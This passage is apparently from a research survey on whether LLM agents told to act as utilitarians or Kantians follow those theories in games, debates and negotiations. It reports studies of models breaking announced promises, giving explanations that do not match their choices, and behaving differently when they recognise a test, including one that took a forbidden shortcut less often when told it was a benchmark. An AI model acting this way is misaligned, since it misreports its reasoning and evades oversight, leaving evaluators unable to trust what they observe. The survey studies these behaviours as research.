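Hu and colleagues then moved each agent to a single round with nine strangers. Playing earlier alongside the generous programs made no significant difference overall, and they conclude that the agents had complied strategically without adopting a norm of cooperation. A simpler explanation is that the model's parameters never changed and the agent took only a summary of its beliefs into the new game, so there was little to carry a norm over.

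Agents can also leave out of their reasons a fact that a theory treats as decisive. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, that they had publicly announced a move in one of six games. The models then chose their actual move in private, and on average they departed from the announced move in 56.6% of scenarios. GPT-5.1 rated the reasoning in 20,428 of these departures on a scale from 1 (no mention of the announcement) to 5 (strategic discussion of the departure). For most models, most scores were low.

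A blind coder would probably find that many of these reasons matched the moves, since an agent that argues for a higher payout and then takes it is consistent. But if the agent was told to be a Kantian, leaving the promise out of its maxim would be a serious failure. Coders should therefore record which facts the agent mentions in its reason as well as which move the reason supports.

However, the result is weak evidence of how a Kantian agent would behave. The experimenters told the models to maximise their own payout and asked for "brief reasoning", so some may have left out the promise to save space. Kant's false promise is also one that a person makes while intending to break it, but here the experimenters chose the announcements, so the models made no promise themselves.

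*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's beliefs about a character with how it plays that character in a trust game. The researchers asked two Llama 3.1 models and Gemma 2 27B how traits such as age and openness would affect a person's trust. Each model then played 50 characters, who decided how much of $10 to send to a partner. The median rank correlation between the predicted and actual orders ranged from 0 to 0.83, depending on the model and how the researchers asked.

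Some of these correlations are based on very few groups. Citizenship has only two, so its correlation can only be 1 or −1. The more relevant finding is about beliefs that the researchers put into the prompt.

| Belief in the prompt | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| The model's own, slightly altered | 0.30 | −0.14 | 0.08 |

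The bottom row gives the correlation between the altered belief and what the model did. Even when the altered belief differed only slightly from the model's original one, it had little effect on how the model played. A principle in the prompt might likewise fail to control an agent's choices when it conflicts with the model's defaults, even if the agent can repeat the principle perfectly. But these models are older, and a belief about how young people behave differs from an instruction about how to act.

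More deliberation doesn't necessarily make a model's choices match its stated values more closely. Rakshit and colleagues asked four models which values should guide their advice in 500 situations, then compared the answers with the values reflected in the advice they gave. Reasoning step by step before giving the advice lowered the match in GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and raised it slightly in Gemini 3 Flash. All the changes were small. GPT-4o's score, for example, fell from 0.45 to 0.42 on a scale where random answers score 0.30.

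### Changing one quantity

A stronger test is to change something that matters under the theory and check whether the agent's choice changes with it. Suppose an agent has promised to cooperate in a single anonymous round of the standard game, and the other player has already cooperated. The table shows what a strict act utilitarian, a Kantian and an egoist should do after each of three separate changes.

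| Change | Utilitarian | Kantian | Egoist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | cooperate | cooperate | defect |
| The temptation rises from 5 to 7 | defect | cooperate | defect |
| Every payoff becomes ten times as large | cooperate | cooperate | defect |
| The game continues with probability 0.9 against tit-for-tat | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |

The utilitarian should switch when the temptation passes 6, where the two totals are equal. An agent that just finds large temptations hard to resist could switch anywhere, so testing values such as 5.5 and 6.5 is more demanding than comparing 5 with 7. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) multiplies every payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by the same factor, which changes the size of the stakes but not the best replies. This works as a control because a utilitarian agent that defects only when the payoffs are scaled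 up is not comparing totals.

For a Kantian agent, the informative test is to change a fact that belongs in its maxim. For example, if both players have agreed beforehand that messages may be bluffs, announcing one move and making another is no longer a false promise. The agent's stated maxim should reflect this, even if the agent still decides to cooperate.

To test whether a model reasons from a theory, a change in quantity should also change the theory's verdict. In Ding and colleagues' first two dilemmas, five people are on the main track, and the number on the other track rises from one to four. Every model whose individual choices they print pulled the lever both times, as a utilitarian should. A version with six people on the other track would have been much more informative, because a utilitarian would then leave the lever alone.

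When a study changes several things at once, it is hard to tell which of them changed the models' choices. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* shows that a moral description can have a large effect even when the prompt contains no goal or theory. It had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, each described either in neutral terms or as one of three business situations that raised a moral issue. GPT-4o cooperated 20.1% of the time under the neutral description and 68.1% in the business situations. Models differed widely in the business situations, where average cooperation ranged from 7.9% for Qwen3-235B to 76.3% for GPT-4o-mini.

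Most of the models cooperated more when defecting meant cheating a business partner than when it meant violating the privacy of their own users and a rival company's. One might expect the reverse if they were counting everyone harmed. But the first situation also involves partners with a contract and the second competitors, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) reports the cleanest experiment of this kind, although it also names no theory. An agent can collect a small reward for itself or pay to reveal a hidden danger to its partner. Paying always benefits the team, but it benefits the agent only if its share of the team's reward is greater than 0.35 plus the cost. At a cost of 0.10, a self-interested agent should therefore start paying once its share exceeds 0.45. Malenfant varied the share and the cost, and recorded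 3,015 decisions per model.

GPT-5.6 Sol switched almost exactly where the formula predicts, with an average error of 0.013 across nine costs. Anthropic's Fable 5 never switched. It answered every question about the payoffs correctly but paid in 97.9% of the decisions where paying left it worse off. Claude Opus 4.8 had an average error of 0.030 but still paid in 46.3% of such decisions, so experimenters should check the whole range of choices as well as the switching point.

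Some of the explanations acknowledged the agent's loss and put the partner's safety first. Those reasons match the choices, which would raise a kappa score. But if the prompt had told Fable 5 to be an egoist, the same choices would have shown that it wasn't acting on the theory. Bad arithmetic couldn't have been the cause, because Fable 5's comprehension was perfect.

Wang's poker experiment shows more precisely where this kind of failure occurs. The models had to write down their chance of winning, the chance they needed to justify staying in, the rule they were applying and their decision. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated its chance of winning at 42% and the required chance at 16.7%. It should have raised under its own rule, but it only called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Wang found 218 decisions where the model's estimates were reasonable but its decision broke the rule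 it had just stated, and all but one of these decisions were more cautious than the rule.

Careless reasoning would produce errors in both directions, so this one-sided pattern suggests that a cautious default overrides the rule. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically cut these errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. An experimenter could similarly ask a utilitarian agent to state the total for each move, the principle and the decision. If the totals were right and the wrong decisions all leaned towards the stereotype, that would be strong evidence of caricature. But asking for totals also reminds the agent to work them out, which it might not otherwise do.

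Another test of an explanation is how well it helps predict the model's next choice. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) showed five predictor models one of a model's answers, with and without its explanation, and asked them to predict the model's answer to a slightly different question. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, mostly about health and business. Depending on the model, the explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors, so they carry information about how models decide. But in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

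GPT-5.2 gave one of the misleading explanations in a scenario where a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle rules out swerving in both cases, so it can't explain both choices.

The same method would work for agents told to follow a named theory. A utilitarian agent that cooperates at a temptation of 5 "because 6 points is more than 5" should defect at 7 if it acts on that reason, while one that cooperates "because utilitarians care about others" should keep cooperating.

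Mayne and colleagues warn that changing a single feature can miss how features interact. This can happen in the prisoner's dilemma. When the temptation is 5, a utilitarian's best move is the same whatever the other player does, but when it is 7, the best move depends on what the other player does. An agent that had only learned to defect whenever the temptation exceeds 6 could pass a test that varied only the temptation, but it would wrongly defect against a known defector.

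## Whether agents with opposed theories push each other to extremes

Mutual polarization occurs when agents with opposed theories move further apart because of their exchange. For example, if a utilitarian agent and a Kantian agent discuss whether someone may break a promise to bring about a better result, the utilitarian might come to treat promises as worthless and the Kantian to reject every exception. An experiment that puts such agents together could then produce caricatures that neither agent's prompt would have produced by itself.

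Two agents that argue at length without changing their positions are disagreeing but not polarizing. If only the Kantian moves further away, the gap widens but the polarization isn't mutual. Even without an opponent, people tend to become more extreme after talking to others who already agree with them. Cass Sunstein called this the law of group polarization in 2002.

Agents can move apart without becoming caricatures. In the earlier one-round game with a promise to cooperate, a strict act utilitarian and a Kantian should make opposite choices at a temptation of 7, so two hesitant agents that moved apart would be getting closer to their theories. At a temptation of 5, both should keep the promise, so a discussion that pushed the utilitarian agent towards breaking it would move that agent away from its theory.

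### Measuring the opponent's effect

An experimenter needs to measure each agent's position when it answers alone, after it talks to an opponent, after it talks to an ally with the same theory, and after the same number of turns in which neutral text of about the same length replaces a partner's messages. In the invented results below, agents rate from 0 to 100 how acceptable it is to break a promise for a better outcome.

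| Condition | Utilitarian | Kantian | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, alone | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Six turns, no partner | 78 | 23 | 55 |
| Six turns with an ally | 80 | 22 | 58 |
| Six turns with an opponent | 85 | 20 | 65 |

Someone who compared only the first and last rows would credit the opponent with widening the gap by 25 points. But the gap grows by 15 points with no partner, so the opponent accounts for

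$$(65 - 40) - (55 - 40) = 10.$$

The utilitarian contributes 7 of those 10 points and the Kantian 3, so the polarization is mutual. Talking to an ally also adds 3 points, so the other 7 depend on the partner being an opponent. Estimates like these need many runs. The 10-point effect combines four averages, so if each has a standard error of 2 points, the effect has a standard error of 4.

Models often change their answers without a partner. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave five copies of GPT-4o factual multiple-choice questions and studied the ones on which the copies disagreed. The copies changed 37% of their answers when simply asked to reconsider, 47% when they saw one another's answers, and 51% when they also saw the reasoning. The rate without a partner ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus, so it has to be measured separately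 for each model. The rate also depends on the wording of the request. On a harder set of questions, GPT-4o changed 9% of its answers when neutrally asked to answer again and 17% when asked to reconsider.

The no-partner condition also corrects for how experimenters choose pairs. Many studies pair agents that have just disagreed. Some of those agents disagreed only by chance, so their answers would be closer on average if they were asked again. Without the no-partner condition, this shift could hide real polarization.

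### What might push agents apart or together

A utilitarian agent that knows its opponent is a Kantian may stress the points on which the two theories differ. The harness also usually repeats the role instruction at every turn, which reminds the agent that it is a utilitarian. The agent's earlier statements stay in its prompt too, and a natural way to continue the text is to defend them.

The strongest evidence is for the effect of an agent's own earlier statements. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, September 2026) measured the probability that two open models gave to the answer they held. When their own answer was in the prompt, that probability rose from 46% to 93% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 78% to 99% for Inkling. This effect would keep an agent at its current position, so it explains steady disagreement better than growing disagreement. It would lead to extremes mainly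 if the agent's first statement was already exaggerated.

Assigning agents different roles can create a gap between their views before they debate. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to rate who was more to blame in everyday conflicts, from 1 (the narrator) to 5 (the other party). It averaged 3.30 when told to imagine being the narrator and 1.82 when told to imagine being the other party. An experimenter who saw only the debate that followed might think it had caused the gap.

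Competition seems to make models more confident. Prasad (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models hold three-round policy debates and privately rate their chances of winning. Even when models debated identical copies of themselves, their average estimate rose from 64% to 75%. When they were told that their chance was exactly 50%, it still rose from 50% to 57%. This is only indirect evidence of polarization, because an agent can become surer of winning without adopting a more extreme position.

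Other influences pull agents together. Developers train chatbots to be agreeable, and two agents that run on the same model share its defaults even when their prompts differ. *The Social Laboratory* (2025) reports an average convergence score of 0.88 after three rounds in 362 debates between agents with different personas, although the agents were not told to seek agreement. All the agents ran on a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. The score reflects how similar the final statements were in meaning, but opposite conclusions in similar words might also score fairly high.

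Neither research on people nor simulations with many agents settles whether agents with opposed theories will push each other to extremes. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) describes how people often dismiss opposing evidence and become more entrenched, but argues that text written with a model's help polarizes by affirming existing views. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) cites some simulations in which agents converge and others in which they form echo chambers and polarize.

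### Groups of like-minded agents

Keshmirian and colleagues studied groups in which every member was a copy of the same model. The six models included GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, and none was assigned a theory. Each model rated moral dilemmas alone, then copies of it discussed them in groups of two or three for six rounds and were told to work towards a shared judgment. When a dilemma involved directly harming one person to help others, the odds of a higher acceptability rating were about 1.8 times as high in groups as alone. Ratings of indirect harm, such as flipping a switch, didn't change significantly. GPT-4.1 shifted significantly only in groups of three.

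On the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, willingness to harm some people for a greater good rose in five of the six models. The text also reports an overall increase in equal concern for everyone, but that result is unclear because five of the six estimates for individual models are negative. A group that accepted more harm without more concern for everyone would resemble the ruthless stereotype of a utilitarian, even though nobody had told it to be one.

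If the models started out opposed to direct harm, as most models in earlier tests did, they moved towards the middle of the scale, unlike people in group polarization, who move further in the direction they already leaned. The models that worked alone also didn't go through six rounds, so some of the increase may come from the extra turns.

A general shift of this kind could leave the gap between a utilitarian and a Kantian unchanged. Suppose conversation with any partner raised each agent's acceptance of harm by 8 points, moving the utilitarian from 70 to 78 and the Kantian from 30 to 38. The gap would still be 40 points. The utilitarian would have become more extreme and the Kantian less so, and an experimenter could mistake the utilitarian's shift for a reaction to its opponent.

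### Debates between opponents

Political debates are a rough parallel to debates between ethical theories. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) had a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent debate four topics for ten rounds, and ran each debate ten times. Mistral 7B, a small model, rated the attitude in each statement from 1 to 7. The Democrat and neutral agents mostly stayed near their starting positions, while the Republican agents moved towards them.

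One exception was the Llama 3.2 debate on gun violence, where the Republican agent first moved towards gun control, then reversed and opposed it more strongly. Bandaru and colleagues didn't test the agents without debate partners, so it's hard to say whether the other agents' arguments caused the reversal.

They also tested pairs of agents from the same party, which rarely became more extreme when they debated alone. In Republican pairs, one agent often dropped its persona and took a contrary position. With a neutral agent present, Republican pairs became more extreme on illegal immigration, and Democratic pairs became more extreme on gun violence and abortion. The partisans were told to win over the neutral agent, so they may have been performing for it. Announcing that the debate was about to end also produced larger shifts in the final statements, which adds to this suspicion. Asking an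 agent privately after the debate would measure its position better than its closing speech does.

Liu and colleagues used 131 real conflicts posted online and personas that combined age, gender, country, class, political ideology and personality. Pairs of personas that disagreed took turns responding to each other for up to five rounds. Libertarian personas reached agreement more often than authoritarian ones, as did open and agreeable personas compared with their opposites. Results were broadly similar for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. The models' confidence in their ratings rose whether or not the ratings had changed.

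However, the design makes polarization hard to see. The study paired agents that disagreed and stopped each debate as soon as their ratings were similar. The personas also don't correspond to ethical theories, so an authoritarian persona's refusal to yield isn't evidence that a Kantian one would refuse.

Qian gives the clearest evidence that models can argue without changing position. Groups of two or three models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, answered 50 questions about political and social issues and then debated them. Depending on the group, 71% to 96% of replies strongly agreed with the message they answered when the instructions were friendly, compared with 10% to 19% when they were hostile. Under both kinds of instructions, the models ended with their original answer in 92% to 97% of comparisons, even in groups with models from different developers.

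Qian then privately ordered some models to oppose their partner's main conclusion. The partners changed their answers in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% when nobody was forced to disagree. Opposition weakened these models' support for their own earlier statements, whereas polarization would have strengthened it, even where their answers stayed the same. On a seven-point scale, Qwen3.8-27B's endorsement of its statement was 6.76 after neutral filler and 5.54 after forced opposition. Inkling's fell only from 6.99 to 6.79.

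None of Qian's models was given a persona. An agent told to be a Kantian might respond to opposition quite differently if its instructions lead it to treat concessions as a failure to play its role.

### Panels of ethical personas

Some systems do put agents with opposed theories in the same discussion. In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) used OpenAI's o3 model to simulate two panels of six that each chose a policy for allocating 32 ventilators among 58 patients. Each persona gave an opening statement and a rebuttal, then voted in secret. Both panels included a consequentialist, a virtue ethicist, a nurse and a disability-rights advocate. The first also had a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist, while the second had a Kantian deontologist and a legal adviser.

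Both panels chose the same policy, a lottery that took account of clinical need and fairness and never withdrew a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. But they reached it by different arguments, and all four members who sat on both panels ended the second with a different position than they had in the first. Zohny attributes this to the new members, who drew attention to legal risk, public trust and the moral distress of staff. But each panel debated only once, so the positions might also have changed if the first panel had met again with the same members.

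The persona descriptions could themselves encourage caricature, because they give each theory a typical debating style and a list of "forbidden moves". These details help readers recognise the characters, but the forbidden moves may lead an agent to avoid arguments that its theory permits. A utilitarian, for instance, can argue for keeping a rule because people's trust depends on it.

Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *KITA AI*, describe a similar system for public policy. It gives each agent a demographic background and a value system, and deliberately includes the main conflicting voices. An agent must concede any objection it leaves unanswered. The system reports a failure to agree as a useful result, so that officials can see what divides the parties. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues don't measure whether the agents moved apart during the debate. If the agents did, the format could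 have partly created the conflict that officials see.

### What the theories advise in a negotiation

Negotiations are more revealing than debates because the theories have implications for when to settle. Agents in a debate can disagree forever without losing anything.

A utilitarian has a reason to settle whenever delay destroys value. Take the earlier choice between giving two towns unequal shares of aid, which produces 14 points of well-being, and giving them equal shares, which produces 12. The other party insists on equal shares, and each round without agreement destroys a tenth of the aid's value. If the utilitarian holds out for one round and then gives in if necessary, with a chance p of winning the other party over, the expected total is 0.9 × (14p + 12(1 − p)). Holding out is better than settling at once only if

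$$0.9\,(12 + 2p) > 12, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac23.$$

Holding out for two rounds is never worthwhile, because even certain success would produce only 14 × 0.81 = 11.3 points. A utilitarian agent that keeps demanding the best plan while the aid shrinks causes the kind of loss it should prevent under its own theory. It could defend the delay only by citing a later benefit, such as better agreements in future negotiations.

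A Kantian has to respect the other party as someone who chooses their own goals and makes their own decisions. This rules out winning agreement by deceit and gives the Kantian a reason to look for terms the other party could accept knowing all the facts. A Kantian may still refuse some terms, but can usually compromise on how much to help others, since the duty to help sets no fixed amount.

Either agent's refusal to compromise may therefore be a sign of caricature, depending on the issue. An experimenter could have the pair negotiate once over how much each side should give to charity and once over whether to deceive a customer. A faithful Kantian might bargain in the first case and refuse in the second, while an agent playing a rigid Kantian would refuse in both. An agent that compromised in both would probably be doing so because the model is generally agreeable.

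### Negotiations between agents with different values

No published study appears to have measured how agents with opposed ethical theories shift when they negotiate with each other. The closest is *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026). In each of its 600 simulated debates, two agents spent three rounds discussing how to divide scarce hospital resources among eight patients. The agents ran on Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. One agent had access to documents on an ethical framework, while the other had either no framework or instructions to discriminate by traits such as race and age.

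Agents given an ethical framework followed it slightly less closely in their proposals when their partner was biased than when it was neutral. If opposition made agents more extreme, they should have followed it more closely. The proposals of an agent that followed John Rawls's principle of helping the worst-off met, on average, 67% of the worst-off patient's needs with a neutral partner and 59% with a biased one. The utilitarian and egalitarian agents also scored a little worse on their own measures with the biased partner. Chaki and colleagues suggest that the Rawlsian agent compromised while trying to correct its partner's unfairness.

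The utilitarian agent scored 5.17 on expected survival, which utilitarians are supposed to maximise, while an agent that gave extra weight to disadvantaged patients scored 5.54. The egalitarian agent likewise left twice as much inequality as the agent that followed care ethics. These figures need some caution, because survival scores above 5 are hard to explain. If survival chances are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, as the paper describes, eight patients should average a score of about 4 even when all their needs are met.

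In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-14B on negotiations between 25 pairs of opposed personas, such as one that follows protocol strictly and one that improvises. The pairs had seven turns to agree but usually needed only about two. They agreed about 91% of the time early in training and 97% later. These rates are high partly because the researchers prompted each agent to consider the other's aims and gave no reward in training when a negotiation failed.

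Agreement can also leave the conflict unresolved. One negotiation concerns a therapist whose client has admitted to a crime for which someone else is in prison. One agent is supposed to protect the client's confidentiality and the other to seek justice for the prisoner. They agree that the therapist should encourage the client to confess voluntarily, and according to the final answer, this ensures the prisoner's release. The answer doesn't cover what the therapist should do if the client refuses, which is the only situation in which the two aims conflict. To find out whether the agents had kept to their principles, an experimenter would have to add that refusal to the scenario and let them continue.

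## Where the stereotype comes from: training text, instruction, scoring key or safety training

When an experiment seems to show agents acting out a stereotype of their theory, there are four main explanations:

1. The model learned a textbook version of the theory, so the stereotype is most of what it knows.
2. The model knows more than that but reads "you are a utilitarian" as a request for a performance that people will recognise.
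3. The experimenter's scoring key contains the stereotype, so it rewards exaggerated answers and marks careful ones wrong.
4. Safety training blocks some of what the theory requires, and what remains looks lopsided.

Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they need different remedies. A clearer prompt would help if the stereotype comes from the instruction, but not if it comes from the scoring key.

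### What models have read about the theories

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model given a social identity tends to sound like an outsider describing people with that identity. It suggests that this is because writers rarely mention their own gender or ethnicity, so the words for these identities appear mostly where people describe others. Ethical theories are a little different, since Mill and Singer wrote openly as utilitarians. Still, the word "utilitarian" probably occurs far more often in introductory courses, exam answers and objections to the theory than in work by utilitarians, and those sources discuss trolley problems much more than they discuss Sidgwick.

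Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, looked for this kind of recall by rerunning classic psychology experiments on models, both in their textbook form and with invented content. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, a person has to say which of three lines matches another after several actors have all given the same wrong answer. About a third of real participants go along with the actors. Llama 3.3 70B, when told that it was in an Asch replication and that it valued group harmony, went along in 46.2% of textbook trials, but in only 3.8% when strings of symbols replaced the lines. The same change had a much smaller effect on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, which fell from 96.7% to 85.8%.

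A stereotype that comes from memorised examples should weaken in unfamiliar settings. An agent might readily sacrifice one person for five in a trolley problem but not make the same one-for-five trade-off when the question is about irrigation water. But a stereotype that survives in an unfamiliar setting may still come from training text. In Bose's test of whether describing options as gains or losses changes people's choices, gpt-oss-120B showed a larger effect on invented content than on the textbook scenario. The model may have learned in general what such experiments are supposed to show.

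### Performing for the experimenter

The psychologist Martin Orne described a related problem with human participants in *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (1962). When he asked some acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, they typically asked "Why?", while people who had agreed to take part in an experiment typically asked "Where?" Orne argued that people in experiments try to be good participants, which includes helping to confirm the experimenter's hypothesis. He called the cues that convey this hypothesis demand characteristics. They include the instructions, the procedure and rumours about the study.

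Bose's results suggest that some models respond to such cues. With no persona, gpt-oss-120B never gave the actors' wrong answer when the prompt presented the Asch task as routine, but it did so in 83.3% of trials when the prompt named the experiment. In these answers it stated the correct line and then chose the group's answer instead. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed under either prompt. But the words "Asch conformity experiment" may simply have worked as an instruction to conform. Bose proposes testing this by giving models the name of the wrong experiment, but hasn't yet done so.

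Orne's participants wanted to be useful to science. A model could behave in much the same way without that motive, because preference tuning favours answers that people like. A bigger difference is that Orne worried about cues that reveal an experiment's hidden purpose, whereas "You are a utilitarian" openly tells the agent how to behave. An agent that follows this instruction hasn't spoiled the experiment. The idea of demand characteristics is therefore useful only for what the agent adds to the theory, such as harming someone for no benefit because utilitarians in experiments usually harm someone.

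Orne also suggested describing an experiment to people who wouldn't take part and asking how they would have behaved. If their answers match what real participants did, the cues alone could explain the result. An experimenter could adapt this by asking the same model, in separate conversations, what the theory requires in a situation and what the experimenter probably expects. If the model describes the theory correctly but, when acting in that situation, makes the choice it said the experimenter expects, it probably knows the theory and is performing. If it answers both questions with the stereotype's choice, the training text is a better explanation.

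Hiding the purpose of an experiment from a model can also cause problems. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023), which simulates demand for 40 products at different prices, identifies a bias that arises when researchers simply copy the best practices of human experiments. For example, a simulated shopper who sees a high price might assume that other shops have raised their prices too. Similarly, an agent that sees the temptation payoff rise from 5 to 7 without knowing why might assume that its opponent is more ruthless.

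### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is in a test rather than in ordinary use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, found that 12 models could do this much better than chance. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, they would rate the test transcript as more test-like about 76% to 89% of the time. In each closed-source family, the newest model did best.

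Recognising a test sometimes changes a model's behaviour a great deal. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed (57% to 53%). This was a quick experiment on a single task.

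How a model interprets a test may affect its behavior more than whether it notices the test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models respected warnings less often in a test than in comparable real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% where they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions.

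An agent told to be utilitarian may therefore exaggerate the role if it guesses that the experimenter wants a vivid utilitarian. It may also refuse to do what utilitarianism requires if it suspects that the role is a safety test meant to tempt it into harmful behavior. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link models' remarks about being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores.

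### A scoring key that contains the stereotype

*Incoherent by Design?*, published in August 2026, tests whether models apply one ethical theory consistently. It uses three small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. For each of four situations and three theories (deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics), every model answered three versions of a question, giving 108 answers. The wording was meant to suggest the theory without naming it. Human annotators and agents based on Google's Gemini translated the answers into modal logic, which has symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permitted. The researchers then checked each set of three answers, pair by pair, for contradictions.

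The paper's highest contradiction rate, 78%, comes from a single situation under deontology, where seven of nine pairs contradicted each other. In that situation, a woman dying with dementia keeps asking for her husband, who has been dead for five years, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. In the other three situations, two of 27 deontological pairs contradicted each other. The rows of the paper's tables give 9 contradictory pairs out of 36 under deontology, 7 under utilitarianism and 3 under virtue ethics. The paper's printed averages for utilitarianism (22%) and virtue ethics (about 14%) are higher than the rates calculated from these counts.

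The prompts may have caused some of the conflicts. One version of the dementia question asks whether it is morally correct to lie, and describes the lie as a breach of the duty to tell the truth. Another asks whether it is correct to tell the truth, and describes doing so as putting a rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Both versions count as deontological, even though they concern opposite acts and stress opposing duties.

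The method can also find a contradiction where there isn't one. Llama's answer to the first version was that the moral correctness of the choice (M) depends on motivations and consequences (B). Its answer to the second was that this depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother (W) and considering long-term consequences (E). The translations, with ○ for "it is obligatory that", are

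$$M \leftrightarrow B \qquad \text{and} \qquad M \leftrightarrow \bigcirc(W \wedge E).$$

So B is true exactly when ○(W ∧ E) is true. Both formulas can be true together, so they don't contradict each other, but the researchers count this as a conflict because B describes a basis for the decision and the other side states an obligation. Two cautious answers that say roughly the same thing therefore lower the model's score.

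Under utilitarianism, a model may be right to change its answer between versions of a question. In one version of a question about library funding, supporting small rural branches raises welfare enough to outweigh the convenience of city users. In another, dividing the money evenly lowers total library use. A utilitarian has good reason to support the smaller branches in the first version and to doubt the even split in the second.

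The definitions have a similar problem. The paper defines deontology as disregarding the outcomes of actions, but deontologists deny only that outcomes are all that matters. Kant's duty to help others, for instance, requires considering which acts would help. One of the situations also associates utilitarianism with cold reasoning. A hospital director can fund palliative care for ten dying children out of compassion, or use "cold reasoning" to fund screening that saves 50 adults a year. But someone could also choose the screening out of compassion.

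Because the paper scores consistency, these definitions don't determine which of its answers count as correct. But someone could use them as a scoring key for the dementia case, with one point each for citing a duty, ignoring outcomes and refusing to lie. "Lying is wrong whatever happens" would earn all three. A more careful Kantian agent might refuse to lie but invite the mother to talk about her husband, because it also has a duty to spare her distress. It would lose the point for ignoring outcomes, and the experimenter might conclude that it had switched to utilitarian reasoning. A utilitarian key that gave a point for detachment would likewise penalise an agent for mentioning grief, which a utilitarian should count as a loss of well-being.

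### Morally programmed models and the people who talk to them

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built a deontological and a utilitarian version of GPT-4o and had people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of them. They report that both versions reliably gave answers in line with the intended principles in a validation study, with details in a supplement. Such a check is only as good as its definition of the principles, and the study defines them narrowly when it measures people's moral leanings.

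In half the dilemmas, a harmful act leads to a better overall outcome, and in the other half a similar act doesn't do enough good to justify the harm. If a person rejects a share r₁ of the harmful acts in the first half and r₂ in the second, the standard formulas for this method are

$$U = r_2 - r_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad D = \frac{r_1}{1-U},$$

where U is the utilitarian leaning and D the deontological one. Someone who rejects every harmful act has U=0 and D=1, the highest possible deontological score, whether they applied the universal law test or just dislike harming people.

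People's leanings changed a lot. In the first experiment, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone, discussed them with a model a week later, and answered alone again two weeks after that. The scores below are Lyu and colleagues' adjusted versions of U and D, which had a standard deviation of about 0.8 at the start.

| Model and leaning measured | Before | After discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
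| Deontological model, deontological leaning | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Utilitarian model, utilitarian leaning | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Both groups shifted by about one standard deviation and had kept over 70% of that shift at the follow-up. The other leaning hardly changed in either group. Lyu and colleagues infer that people had internalised the arguments, but the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas, so some participants may have remembered their earlier decisions.

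In a second experiment, with 274 Americans, those who talked to the deontological model had stronger deontological leanings than a control group. People with stronger deontological leanings were less willing to vote for any of 11 new policies, including mandatory vaccination, gun restrictions and the torture of terrorists. Kant's theory gives strong reasons to oppose torture but no general reason to prefer existing laws. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this pattern because they expected the model to make people avoid acts that might violate a moral value. Avoiding such acts is closer to caution than to Kant's theory, so the model may have passed on a stereotype. The utilitarian model also affected people's leanings, but this didn't consistently change their views on policy.

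### What safety training leaves behind

Suppose a utilitarian agent faces 20 situations. Ten require it to give something up, and ten require it to harm one person to help several others. The agent makes all ten sacrifices, but it refuses to answer eight of the questions about harm and answers the other two correctly. An experimenter who discards refusals would report a score of 12 out of 12. One who counts refusals as mistakes would report 12 out of 20, and the agent would resemble the selfless stereotype of a utilitarian. Experimenters don't always give readers enough information to tell how refusals affected the score. Wang and colleagues reviewed 12 published experiments, and only four reported the proportion of invalid answers, which include refusals.

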